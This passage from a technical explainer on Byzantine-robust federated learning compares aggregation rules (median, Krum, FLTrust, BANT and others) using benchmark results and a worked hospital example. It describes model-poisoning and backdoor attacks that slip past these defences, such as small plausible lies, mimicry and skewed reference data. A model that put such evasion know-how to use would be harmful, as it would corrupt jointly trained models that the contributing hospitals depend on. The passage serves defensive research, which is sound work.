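2. The contributor trains the model on its own data and returns an update.
3. The server applies the update and adds the result to the list as a new model, so the list now has $q+1$ entries.
4. Every contributor tests all the models on its own data and votes for the one with the lowest error. Attackers vote however they like.
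5. The server deletes the model with the fewest votes.

The list must hold at least $1/\gamma$ models, rounded down, where $\gamma$ is the honest share. If 40% of contributors are honest, $1/\gamma$ is 2.5, so the server keeps two models and each vote has three candidates. The candidate with the fewest votes gets at most a third of them, so if all the honest contributors vote for the same model, it gets at least 40% and survives, whatever the attackers do. With 20% honest, the list needs five models.

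Liu and colleagues simulated 35 contributors, 60% of them dishonest, on handwritten characters (FEMNIST), and tested six attacks meant to lower overall accuracy. With a small neural network, at least one model in the list reached 71% accuracy or more under every attack. Plain averaging, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and a size limit each fell to 1% or less under at least one attack. The size limit did better than the list only when the attackers sent random noise, with 78% accuracy against 71%.

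The server has to know in advance the minimum share of contributors who are honest. It also uses only one contributor's training per round, which wastes most of the available computing power. The proof again assumes a bowl-shaped loss, and also that honest contributors' data come from the same distribution, so that they tend to agree on the best model. Someone still has to choose a model from the final list. A hospital can test the models on its own patients' data, but a company with no data of its own can't. None of the six attacks was a backdoor. A backdoored model does well on ordinary data, so honest contributors would probably vote to keep it.

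### Small lies, repeated

Blanchard and colleagues noted in 2017 that once the true gradient is small compared with the noise in honest updates, attackers can use that noise to bias Krum's choice. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that small changes within the normal variation among honest updates could get past all the defences then in use. When 20% of contributors attacked this way, an image classifier's accuracy fell by 50%.

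The damage builds up over repeated rounds. Near the end of training, honest updates average almost zero but still vary, because each contributor uses a different small sample of data. Suppose the five honest values are −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and two attackers both send −0.5. The median is −0.1, so the parameter moves away from its best value. As it moves, the honest updates shift in the opposite direction. The movement stops when the honest average reaches +0.1, because the median of all seven values is then 0. The model stays there for as long as the attackers continue.

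Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that this happens to every rule without a memory. Any such rule leaves the model with an error of at least the order of

$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

where $\delta$ is the dishonest share, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the honest updates and $\mu$ measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. The number of rounds doesn't appear in the formula, so longer training doesn't help. The proof covers the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and nearly every other popular rule.

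A memoryless rule fails because it would give the same result if the contributors swapped names every round. It therefore can't distinguish an attacker whose updates are slightly low in all 1,000 rounds from honest contributors who take turns being slightly low. To detect the pattern, the server needs information about the same contributor over many rounds.

Karimireddy and colleagues provide this through momentum. Each contributor sends a running average of its updates in place of the latest one:

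$$m_t = (1-\beta)\,g_t + \beta\, m_{t-1},$$

where $g_t$ is this round's update and $\beta$ is a number slightly below 1. An honest contributor's random ups and downs largely cancel out over time, while a lie that always points the same way does not. With $\beta=0.9$ and independent noise, the standard deviation of the honest values falls to about 23% of what it was. In the example, the point at which the model gets stuck moves from an honest average of 0.1 to one of about 0.02. An attacker can ignore the instruction and send anything, but it now has much less honest noise to hide in. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training then converges with any combining rule that meets their definition of robustness.

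Momentum works only if the attackers are the same in every round. If a different group can be dishonest each time, the lower bound applies to every method, including those with memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with identification. Registration is easy for a group of hospitals. A phone network probably uses each phone once per training task, so there is no history to average. An open training run has a history for each account, but an attacker can open a new account.

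The same paper also shows that rules based on the middle of the updates can fail even when every contributor is honest and draws data from the same source. If each update is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the number of contributors is odd, the true average is 0, but the median and Krum always return +1 or −1. Karimireddy and colleagues also trained a digit classifier on data in which half the images showed one digit, a quarter showed a second, and so on. With the median, the geometric median or Krum, the model learned only the two most common digits, because updates for the others always looked like outliers.

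Centred clipping uses every update. The server starts from the previous round's combined update, measures how far each new update is from it, and shortens any difference above a limit before averaging. An unusual honest update therefore keeps some influence, while an extreme update has little more influence than a moderately large one. Without momentum, however, centred clipping still lost a lot of accuracy under the attack of Baruch and colleagues.

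### Seventeen defences compared

Researchers usually test a new defence against a few attacks of their own choosing. FLPoison, a benchmark built by Zhang and colleagues, tests 17 defences against 15 attacks under the same conditions. It uses two datasets (the MNIST handwritten digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs) and two training methods, with data spread evenly or unevenly among contributors, for a total of 2,040 settings. Eight of the attacks aim to lower overall accuracy, and seven plant backdoors or mislabel particular classes.

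The table gives averages over all the attacks of each kind. Without an attack, average accuracy was 95.1% on digits and 71.2% on photographs.

| Defence | Accuracy under attack, digits | Accuracy under attack, photographs | Backdoor or mislabelling success, digits | Backdoor or mislabelling success, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
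| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Size limit | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| MultiKrum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Centred clipping | 66.8% | 61.9% | 74.1% | 59.8% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |

FLTrust preserved accuracy best, but it relies on a small clean dataset held by the server as well as the updates. DnC did best against attacks on accuracy among the rules without such data. It finds the direction in which the updates differ most and removes those that lie furthest along it. FLAME came closest to handling both kinds of attack. It groups updates by direction, keeps the main group, limits their size and adds random noise.

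The size limit worked well against attacks on accuracy but did almost nothing against backdoors, which fits the earlier evidence that an attacker can plant a backdoor with updates of ordinary size. Krum and MultiKrum kept backdoors and mislabelling below 10% on photographs, but on digits they were among the six of seventeen defences that did worse than plain averaging against attacks on accuracy.

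The benchmark probably overstates how robust plain averaging is. Its attackers follow fixed recipes, and none of them is the attacker in the lemma, who can set the average to any value. The results measure how well defences handle a set of known attacks, not their worst-case performance.

The fixed recipes also affect the results for subtle attacks. The attack of Baruch and colleagues reduced average accuracy on digits to 57.6%, but accuracy on photographs was still 70.1%, only about one point lower than without an attack. Sending random noise or reversing the direction of one's update, which takes no skill, reduced accuracy on photographs to 50.3% and 54.2% respectively. Zhang and colleagues attribute the subtle attack's weak effect on photographs to its formula for choosing how much to falsify the updates, which gave too small a value and would need adjusting by hand. A patient attacker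 could make that adjustment, so the result is only mildly reassuring.

Some defences also broke down as the share of attackers grew. When Zhang and colleagues raised the share of dishonest contributors from 10% to 48% on digits, accuracy fell by about 35% with Krum and 20% with FLAME, but only about 1% with DnC and FLTrust. Uneven data hurt almost every defence. Under one-step training on digits, accuracy with the median fell from 91.9% with evenly spread data to 52.3% with uneven data. FoolsGold would not run on the photographs because its settings didn't suit them.

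In *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) argue against settling on one rule, such as FLAME or DnC, because many defences depend on unstated assumptions about the attacker. A rule that filters by size, for example, assumes that attackers change the size of their updates. Real attackers can switch methods between rounds, or split into groups so that one sends decoys while another plants a backdoor. No existing defence held up in every case Yue and colleagues tested, so they built a server that switches between rules during training. This improved both the average and the worst results. They then designed a new attack, Trapsetter, which steers the model towards a nearby set of parameters that performs badly. It did 5 to 15% more damage than the best earlier attacks and remained effective against their own switching defence.

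## How can an unusual honest contributor be told from an attacker?

Robust rules limit the influence of outliers, including honest ones. A hospital that treats patients no other hospital sees will send unusual updates, which the server often cannot distinguish from an attacker's. For some mixtures of data, telling them apart is provably impossible under any rule. The known remedies make honest updates more alike before filtering them. This can keep a small group of unusual contributors from being filtered out, but it cannot protect a lone contributor.

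### One hospital with rare patients

Suppose ten honest hospitals train a model to predict how long patients stay. One parameter, $b$, is the number of extra days to add for a rare blood disorder. It starts at 0 and should be 10. Only the tenth hospital treats the disorder. With a step size of 0.1, it proposes a change of 0.1 × (10 − 0) = +1, while the other nine propose 0.

When nine hospitals propose a change of 0 to $b$ and the tenth proposes +1, the plain average is +0.1. Averaging therefore closes 1% of the remaining gap in each round, and $b$ reaches 9.9 after about 460 rounds. The other nine hospitals lose nothing, because $b$ has no effect on their patients. The median of the ten proposals, however, is 0. Krum, which applies the single update closest to its neighbours, also leaves $b$ unchanged, provided the hospitals are otherwise alike. Under either rule, the tenth hospital proposes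 +1 again in the next round and the server discards it again, so longer training doesn't help. Under averaging, the hospital's update would have shrunk as the model learned, so it would have stopped being an outlier.

Momentum doesn't help either. It cancels random noise, which is supposed to expose an attacker's consistent deviation, but the tenth hospital also differs from the others in the same way every round.

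*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) showed that aggregation rules designed to resist attackers can lose accuracy even when every contributor is honest. The experiment used handwritten digits and 20 contributors, with no attackers. Some digits were much rarer than others, and different contributors held different digits. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%. The last three learned only the most common digits. Larger batches fix this when all contributors draw data from the same source, but not when their data differ.

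An attacker can exploit this without sending anything suspicious. In the same paper's "mimic" attack, the dishonest contributors all copy one honest contributor, which makes that contributor's data look more typical than it is. No filter can remove the copies without also removing the original. With 5 attackers among 25 contributors and uneven data, accuracy was 37% with Krum, 64% with the median and 93% with plain averaging.

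### Which hospitals lose accuracy

*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested eight combining rules on data from three real groups of hospitals. One group is six centres with photographs of skin lesions, where the largest centre holds 53.4% of the training images and the smallest 1.9%. The table shows the results when all six centres were honest and had equal weight, and the server guarded against one attacker.

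| Rule | Accuracy, all centres together | Accuracy, worst-served centre |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 49.6% | 43.8% |
| Centred clipping | 49.4% | 43.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 46.5% | 39.5% |
| Median | 44.3% | 37.1% |
| Geometric median | 44.2% | 37.8% |
| MultiKrum | 48.0% | 36.8% |
| Krum | 23.2% | 17.7% |

These figures weight rare and common lesions equally. They are low partly because Malkani trained only a simple classifier on top of fixed image features.

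Here the median gave the largest centre about half of an equal share and the smallest about one and a half shares. In a group of four hospitals with heart-disease data, every rule discounted the smallest, a Swiss hospital with 30 training patients. So the rules discount unusual updates from large and small hospitals alike. Sometimes this does no harm. In the heart-disease group, accuracy at the worst-off hospital was 69.8% with the median and 66.6% with plain averaging.

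Weighting the median by the number of patients made results much worse for the skin centres. Because one centre held more than half the images, the weighted median returned that centre's update. Accuracy at the second-largest centre fell from 74.3% under weighted averaging to 43.1% under the weighted median. Malkani recommends filtering first, with each centre counted equally, and applying the weights afterwards.

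Excluding a hospital entirely can harm it even more. When Malkani trained models without one hospital, they were up to 34 percentage points less accurate on that hospital's patients in the heart group and up to 42 points less accurate in the skin group.

A subtle attack on the heart group also did damage that an average across hospitals would hide. The attacker kept its update within one standard deviation of the honest ones. The worst-served honest hospital lost 0.3 points under plain averaging of the updates and 9.5 points under the median.

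Similar results exist outside medicine. In *Attack of the Tails* (2020), Krum never selected updates from contributors who held photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which were rare in the training data. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) describes a finding by Touat and colleagues that standard robust methods can filter out honest contributors with rare data, especially from minority groups. If the server also pays or scores contributors, an honest contributor who is wrongly flagged loses more than influence over the model. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) lists lost payments, a damaged reputation and exclusion from later projects.

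### How different is too different

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues worked out how much difference between contributors any rule can tolerate. In *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023), they use a measure called $(G,B)$-gradient dissimilarity. Let $H$ be the honest contributors, $\nabla \mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$ the gradient of contributor $i$ at parameters $\theta$, and $\nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\theta)$ the average honest gradient. The condition is that, for every $\theta$,

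$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_i(\theta)-\nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\theta)\rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2\,\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\theta)\rVert^2 .$$

The left side is the variance of the honest gradients. $G$ limits the disagreement that remains at the best shared model, where the average gradient is zero. $B$ limits how fast the disagreement may grow away from that point. Earlier theory used only $G$, but a fixed limit fails even for ordinary linear regression, where the disagreement can grow without bound.

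They proved that no method can guarantee any finite error unless the dishonest share satisfies

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2},$$

where $f$ of the $n$ contributors are dishonest. Below that limit, every method can still be left with an error of at least

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{G^2}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-2f-B^2f} ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is how far the model's loss lies above the best achievable and $\mu$ is the minimum curvature of the loss. With $B=0$, the limit is the familiar one half, and the second fraction becomes $f/(n-2f)$, the lowest robustness coefficient a combining rule can have. With 2 attackers among 20 contributors, that fraction is 0.125 for $B^2=0$, 0.25 for $B^2=4$ and 1 for $B^2=7$. At $B^2=8$ there is no guarantee at all.

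In the ten-hospital example, nine of the gradients for the parameter $b$ are 0 and one has size 10 at the start, so their average has size 1 and their variance is 9. As $b$ improves, the variance stays 9 times the square of the average. This gives $G=0$ and $B^2=9$, so training can tolerate any dishonest share below 1/11.

Now an eleventh hospital joins. It also claims to treat the disorder, and its updates pull $b$ towards 100 days. Either it is lying and the answer is 10, or the tenth hospital is lying and the answer is 100. The other nine know nothing about the disorder. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so any number it picks is wrong by at least 45 days in one of them. The error has no limit, because the liar could have claimed any number of days. The guarantee fails here because one dishonest hospital among eleven reaches the 1/11 threshold.

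In this example, the formula reduces to the condition that there are fewer liars than honest hospitals that treat the disorder. An honest majority in the whole group is not enough, because hospitals without relevant patients cannot settle the dispute.

The general proof has the same structure. One group of $f$ contributors wants the parameters at one point, another group of $f$ wants them at a different point, and the remaining contributors have only a weak preference. Either group could be the dishonest one. $G$ limits how far apart the two points can be, and $B$ limits how weak the remaining contributors' preference can be.

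Experiments by Allouah and colleagues fit the theory. They gave each of ten honest contributors images of a single digit and added between one and nine attackers. All four robust rules they tried failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of the group, although each rule is proven to tolerate any share up to half when contributors' data are alike.

Large models may have an advantage. If a model is flexible enough to fit everybody's data at once, all the honest gradients vanish at the same point and $G$ is zero. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then reach the exact optimum despite attackers, as long as $B$ is small enough. In the rare disorder case, $B$ is too large.

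These limits apply to attackers who can send anything. If dishonest contributors can only mislabel their data, plain averaging may work better. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, give the example of users who mark spam as legitimate while their software runs as intended. False labels can change an update only by a limited amount, while a robust rule discards honest updates even when nobody attacks. They proved that averaging has a smaller error bound than the leading robust rules when honest contributors' data differ enough from one another. An organiser who relies on this result must be sure that nobody can edit the updates.

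### Averaging before filtering

If differences between honest updates cause the trouble, the server can reduce them before it applies a robust rule. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing:

1. The server shuffles the updates into a random order.
2. It divides them into groups of $s$, usually two.
3. It averages each group.
4. It applies the median, Krum or another rule to the group averages.

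Averaging contributions in groups of $s$ divides the variance between honest values by $s$. But one attacker corrupts its whole group's average, so the dishonest share of the averages can be $s$ times the dishonest share of contributors.

Nearest-neighbour mixing involves no chance. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, describe it as follows:

1. For each update, the server finds the $n-f$ nearest updates, counting the update itself.
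2. It replaces the update with their average.
3. It applies a robust rule to the $n$ new values.

Suppose that three of the ten hospitals treat the rare disorder, and the server allows for one attacker. Seven hospitals propose 0 and three propose +1, so the honest average is 0.3. The median is 0, so $b$ never changes. With bucketing in pairs, the three hospitals proposing +1 fall in separate pairs in two thirds of rounds, and the five pair averages are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, with a median of 0.5. In the other rounds the median is 0, so the average change is 0.33. With mixing, each 0 becomes 2/9 (the average of seven 0s and two 1s) and each 1 becomes 3/9, so the median is 0.22 in every round.

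If only two hospitals treat the disorder, mixing still moves $b$ by 0.11, while bucketing in pairs leaves it at 0. If only one does, neither method moves it. The theory requires this, because a server that allows for one dishonest hospital can't act on evidence from only one hospital.

In the digit experiment without attackers, bucketing in pairs raised the median's accuracy from 80.4% to 95.6% and Krum's from 89.9% to 93.3%. Against the mimic attack, it raised Krum's accuracy only from 37% to 53%.

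Mixing did better under stronger attacks. Allouah and colleagues tested five attacks on training with digit data that was divided very unevenly, using 17 contributors, 4 of them dishonest. The table gives each method's accuracy under its most damaging attack. Without attackers, averaging reached 98% accuracy.

| Rule | Alone | After bucketing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
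| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |
| Median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |

These are the highest accuracies reached during training, so final accuracies could be lower. Still, mixing had the highest worst-case accuracy with every rule, and it takes the server about as much computing as Krum. It also has a guarantee that doesn't depend on the outcome of a random shuffle.

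Pairing contributors helps less when there are few of them. Malkani points out that pairing is useless with four hospitals, because one attacker spoils one of only two pairs. With six hospitals, two of the three pairs are unaffected.

### Learning the weights

Most robust rules treat all the contributors they keep as equals. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, let the server learn a weight for each contributor along with the model. Their method, FedLAW, looks for the parameters $\theta$ and weights $w_i$ that minimise

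$$\sum_{i=1}^n w_i f_i(\theta),$$

where $f_i$ is contributor $i$'s loss. The weights must add up to 1, none may exceed a cap, and at most $s$ may be above zero. Each update takes two exchanges:

1. Contributors send their gradients, and the server builds a trial model using the current weights.
2. Contributors report their loss and gradient on the trial model.
3. The server raises the weights of contributors whose gradients agree with the combined direction and lowers those of contributors with high losses. It then sets all but the $s$ largest weights to zero.
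4. It recomputes the real update with the new weights.

FedLAW was tested with 200 contributors, up to 40% of them malicious. When 40% flipped labels on CIFAR-10 photographs, it reached 70.5% accuracy, against 62.2% for the best alternative. When the malicious contributors reversed their gradients and the data were more uneven, it reached 59.4%, against 56.2%.

This is good evidence for average accuracy, but the method doesn't look promising for the hospital with rare patients. That hospital has a high loss because the model has not yet learned its cases, and a high loss lowers its weight. The limit of $s$ also means some contributors get no weight even if everyone is honest. Parsa and colleagues present the method as fairer to contributors with unusual data, but their main results are average accuracies, which would hide the exclusion of one such contributor.

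### Tuning the model locally

Another reply is that hospitals don't all need the same model. With personalisation, each contributor adapts the shared model to its own data, so the tenth hospital could learn $b$ by itself. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, studied how far such a contributor should rely on the others. Contributor $i$ minimises

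$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_i),$$

where $\lambda=0$ means learning alone and $\lambda=1$ means full collaboration. For the simple task of estimating an average, the value that minimises their bound on the error is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{v}{(1+\kappa)\,v + d^2 + \kappa\Delta^2}.$$

Here $v$ is roughly the squared error of the contributor's own estimate, $d$ is its distance from the honest average, $\Delta^2$ is the average squared distance across honest contributors, and $\kappa$ is the combining rule's robustness coefficient. If $v$ and $\Delta^2$ are both 1 and $\kappa$ is 0.33, a typical hospital with $d=1$ should give the group's estimate a weight of 0.38, while an unusual one with $d=3$ should give it only 0.09. More attackers raise $\kappa$, which lowers this weight for every contributor.

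In a simulation with 600 contributors, 150 of them dishonest, the right mixture of local and collaborative learning had half the error of learning alone. The same study found that learning alone is often better when the task is easy enough to learn from a contributor's own data.

So personalisation is least useful to the hospitals that need it most. A hospital with 30 unusual patients has too few cases to learn from alone, and the shared model it starts from may have learned nothing from those patients. The shared model may also contain a backdoor. Local training can weaken a backdoor, but *DCInject* (2026) describes an attack designed to survive it by changing image features that all the personalised models share. The hospital's own data is unlikely to contain the trigger, so neither training nor testing on that data would reveal the backdoor.

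## What can a contribution be measured against?

Medians, Krum and bucketing compare contributors only with one another. If a rare blood disorder adds 10 days in one hospital's records and 100 in another's, a server with no other evidence cannot choose between them. A few trusted patient records would help the server decide, though someone has to select those records. With trusted data, the server can also judge each update independently of the others and work out how much each contributor should be paid.

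### Comparing directions

The best-known method of this kind is FLTrust. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the server a small clean dataset of its own, usually 100 examples, which employees could collect and label by hand. Each round works as follows:

1. Every contributor trains the current model and returns an update $g_i$.
2. The server trains the same model on its own data, which gives a reference update $g_0$.
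3. The server scores each update by its cosine similarity to the reference. This is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Negative scores become zero.
4. It rescales every update to the length of the reference.
5. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by score, and applies the result.

In symbols, the score $s_i$ and the combined update $g$ are

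$$s_i=\max\left(0,\frac{g_i\cdot g_0}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert}\right),\qquad g=\frac{1}{\sum_j s_j}\sum_i s_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i .$$

Take a model with two parameters and a reference update of (1, 0).

| Contributor | Update | Score | Rescaled | Score × rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | (2, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B, honest | (3, 4) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.36, 0.48) |
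| C, attacker | (−10, 0) | 0 | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| D, honest | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

The last column sums to (1.36, 0.48). Dividing by the total score of 1.6 gives (0.85, 0.30), whereas a plain average would have given (−1.25, 1.25), which moves the first parameter the wrong way.

D is honest but scores zero, like the attacker, because its patients bear only on the second parameter and the reference data contain no patients like them. If the server had included some, and the reference had come out as (0.8, 0.6), D would have scored 0.6. Whoever picks the reference data is therefore a curator on a small scale, deciding which patients count before any hospital has sent anything.

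An attacker who knows the rule can also do better than C did. If C sends (1, −1), it scores 0.71, and the combined update becomes (0.81, −0.01). C has cancelled B's contribution to the second parameter. The first parameter still moves the right way, because any update with a positive score points at least partly along the reference. FLTrust offers much less protection on matters the reference data don't cover.

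The protection is good when the reference data cover the question. Suppose they include a few patients with the blood disorder who happened to stay 12 extra days, and consider only the two hospitals that disagree. While the model's estimate is below 10, the updates from both hospitals and the server raise it, and rescaling removes the advantage of the liar's larger update. Between 10 and 12, the honest hospital's update would lower the estimate while the server's would raise it, so the honest hospital scores zero and the liar pushes the estimate up. Above 12, the server's update would lower the estimate, so the liar scores zero. The estimate settles at 12, which is off by 2 days, whereas without this protection the error could have been any size.

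The liar's harm is therefore limited to about the size of the error in the reference data. Cao and colleagues proved a similar limit for any number of attackers, with an error that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the reference dataset's size. The proof assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that the server and all contributors draw data from the same source, which rules out contributors like D. The error also grows with the number of parameters, so with 100 examples the proof guarantees almost nothing for a large network.

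### How FLTrust has held up

The original experiments went well beyond the theoretical guarantees. Cao and colleagues used six datasets, usually with 100 contributors, 20% of them dishonest. On CIFAR-10 photographs, FLTrust's error rate was 18% without an attack and at most 20% under any attack tested, including one they designed against FLTrust. That attack raised the error rate to 90% for plain averaging and 82% for the median. The model-replacement backdoor succeeded at most 3% of the time on any dataset. FLTrust tolerated 40% to 60% dishonest contributors, depending on the dataset.

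The contributors' updates still made the model much more accurate. On digit data divided unevenly among contributors, a server that trained only on its own 100 examples had an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

The weak point was the choice of reference data. Cao and colleagues skewed the reference set for the same digits by drawing more of it from a single digit:

| Share of reference data from one digit | Error, no attack | Error, attack designed for FLTrust |
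|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 5% | 6% |
| 40% | 6% | 8% |
| 60% | 8% | 13% |
| 80% | 11% | 90% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% |

A moderate skew does little harm, but an organiser who checks accuracy only when no attacker is present could easily miss the danger at 80%. *XFED* (2026) reports the same pattern on shopping records. FLTrust withstood every attack tried there when its reference set was representative, but a more biased set lowered its accuracy and made it easier to attack.

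*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) describes a later attack in which dishonest contributors push the parameters in the same directions every round, so that small effects add up. It reports that the attack breaks several defences, including FLTrust. FLTrust was also weak against backdoors and mislabelling in the FLPoison benchmark, where these attacks succeeded 46% of the time on photographs.

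FLTrust has difficulty spotting poisoned data because most of a poisoner's update is ordinary learning. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, tested this on a sketch-recognition model with ten contributors and a generous reference set of 1,000 examples. Dishonest contributors stamped a pattern on 20% of their training sketches and relabelled them as doughnuts. Under plain averaging, the backdoor worked 21.9% of the time with three dishonest contributors and 31.3% with five. FLTrust cut this to 1.8% and 4.0%. But every contributor got a positive score in every round, with honest ones averaging about 0.4 and dishonest ones about 0.2, so the defence weakened the attack without excluding the attackers. With five attackers, the backdoor was still slowly gaining strength when training ended. When all ten contributors were dishonest, it worked half the time, almost as often as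 without a defence.

*FoggyTrust* (2026) calculated the scores within groups of ten contributors, whereas FLTrust would score 100 together. This helped against altered updates but not against flipped labels, which produce plausible updates that agree with one another.

### Testing the loss before and after

The server can test directly whether an update is useful by applying it to a copy of the model and measuring the loss on trusted data before and after. The update's direction is only an indirect sign of usefulness.

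Suppose the estimated stay for the blood disorder is 8 days, the trusted patients stayed 12 days, and the loss is the squared difference, which is 16. An update of +1 lowers the loss to 9, and one of +4 lowers it to zero. An update of +8 overshoots and leaves the loss at 16, and +10 raises it to 36. FLTrust would score all four updates at 1, while the loss test would rank +4 first, followed by +1, +8 and +10.

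Zeno, a method from 2019, already scored updates this way. *Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025) reports that Zeno needs an estimate of how many contributors are dishonest and fails if the estimate is wrong. The paper also reports a mistake in Zeno's proof, which treats each round's new model as independent of the fresh trusted sample drawn that round, even though the sample helped to choose the model.

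Their own method, BANT (short for Byzantine antidote), adds a memory. Let $\ell$ be the current model's loss on the trusted data and $\ell_i$ the loss after contributor $i$'s update alone. The contributor's weight in round $t$ is

$$\omega_i^t=(1-\beta)\,\omega_i^{t-1}+\beta\,\frac{\max(0,\ell-\ell_i)}{\sum_j\max(0,\ell-\ell_j)},$$

where $\beta$, which was 0.5 in the experiments, sets how fast old behaviour fades. The server then applies only the updates that lowered the loss in this round, using these weights.

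For example, three contributors start with weights of 1/3. An honest one lowers the loss by 0.3, an attacker raises it by 5, and a second attacker lowers it by 0.1 to appear honest. Their shares of the improvement are 0.75, 0 and 0.25, and averaging these with the old weights gives new weights of 0.54, 0.17 and 0.29. The server ignores the first attacker's update in this round, but that attacker keeps a weight of 0.17 for any later round in which it lowers the loss. Molodtsov and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but accept it because an honest update sometimes raises the loss by chance, and if the old weight didn't count, one such round would reduce the contributor's weight to zero.

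No step relies on a majority vote, so dishonest contributors can't control the result just by outnumbering honest ones. The proof requires only one honest worker, which can be the server itself. The dishonest contributors may also change from round to round, which momentum-based defenses cannot handle. The remaining error depends on how much honest contributors' data differ and on the size of the trusted set.

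Molodtsov and colleagues tested BANT and a variant, AutoBANT, on CIFAR-10 with ten contributors and 500 trusted images. AutoBANT searches for the mixture of updates that most reduces the loss on the trusted images. The table shows accuracy, where guessing would achieve 10%.

| Method | No attack | Half flip labels | 60% reverse updates | Half send noise | 40% send small, plausible lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
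| Averaging | 90.2% | 20.7% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| FLTrust | 76.7% | 69.4% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Zeno | 91.0% | 15.6% | 41.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| BANT | 86.4% | 86.1% | 84.6% | 84.6% | 85.6% |
| AutoBANT | 90.6% | 88.4% | 78.3% | 89.8% | 88.2% |

BANT lowers accuracy by about four points when nobody attacks, so it is worth using only if a dishonest majority is a serious possibility.

FLTrust's collapse here contradicts the original experiments, in which it survived similar shares of attackers. Longer local training may explain the difference. Cao and colleagues had contributors take one training step per round, while Molodtsov and colleagues had them work through all their data, which leaves honest updates pointing in more varied directions. The honest contributors in the sketch experiment, who also worked through all their data, scored only about 0.4, which leaves a smaller gap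 between their scores and an attacker's.

In the medical test, which was closer to real use, five hospitals trained a model to find heart abnormalities in electrocardiograms. The trusted set was 100 recordings from a public collection that belonged to none of them. MBZUAI's *The search for an antidote to Byzantine attacks* (2026), an account from the university where several of the researchers work, points out that badly trained doctors who mislabel records would cause the same trouble as saboteurs. With 60% of the hospitals flipping labels, BANT scored 0.956 for atrial fibrillation on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, as good as without an attack. When four of the five sent reversed versions of the honest average, it still scored 0.946. That attack had a larger effect on the F1 score, which is stricter about false alarms when a disease is rare and fell from 0.830 to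 0.676.

These tests did not include backdoor attacks, which a loss test on ordinary records would probably miss. An attacker can also download public reference data and train on the same records used for the test. How well the test works for hospitals with rare patients depends on whether the trusted set includes similar patients.

Loss tests are also useful when everybody is honest. *VARS-FL* (Lakas and Ferrag, 2026) used them to choose which of 100 simulated devices took part in each round of training an intrusion detector, and reached 80% accuracy in up to 36% fewer rounds. Gauntlet, the scheme that pays contributors to the open Covenant-72B training run, uses a similar before-and-after test.

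### Paying for what each contributor adds

Setting payments is harder than filtering because contributions overlap. Suppose two companies hold identical datasets, and training on either or both raises a model's score by 80 points. Testing each dataset alone credits both companies with 80 points, which pays for the same improvement twice. Removing each dataset in turn from the full group credits both companies with nothing, because the other's data make up for the loss.

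The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, takes a middle course. Imagine that contributors join one at a time in random order, and that each gets credit for the improvement it causes on arrival. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. If $v(T)$ is the score of a model trained with the group $T$, and there are $n$ contributors, then contributor $i$ receives

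$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\not\ni i}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)\big).$$

In the example, whichever company comes first gets 80 and the other gets 0, so each averages 40. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) explains that this averaging is the only rule with four properties people usually want from a fair division: the payments add up to the total, equally useful contributors get equal pay, a useless contributor gets nothing, and payments for separate tasks can be added together.

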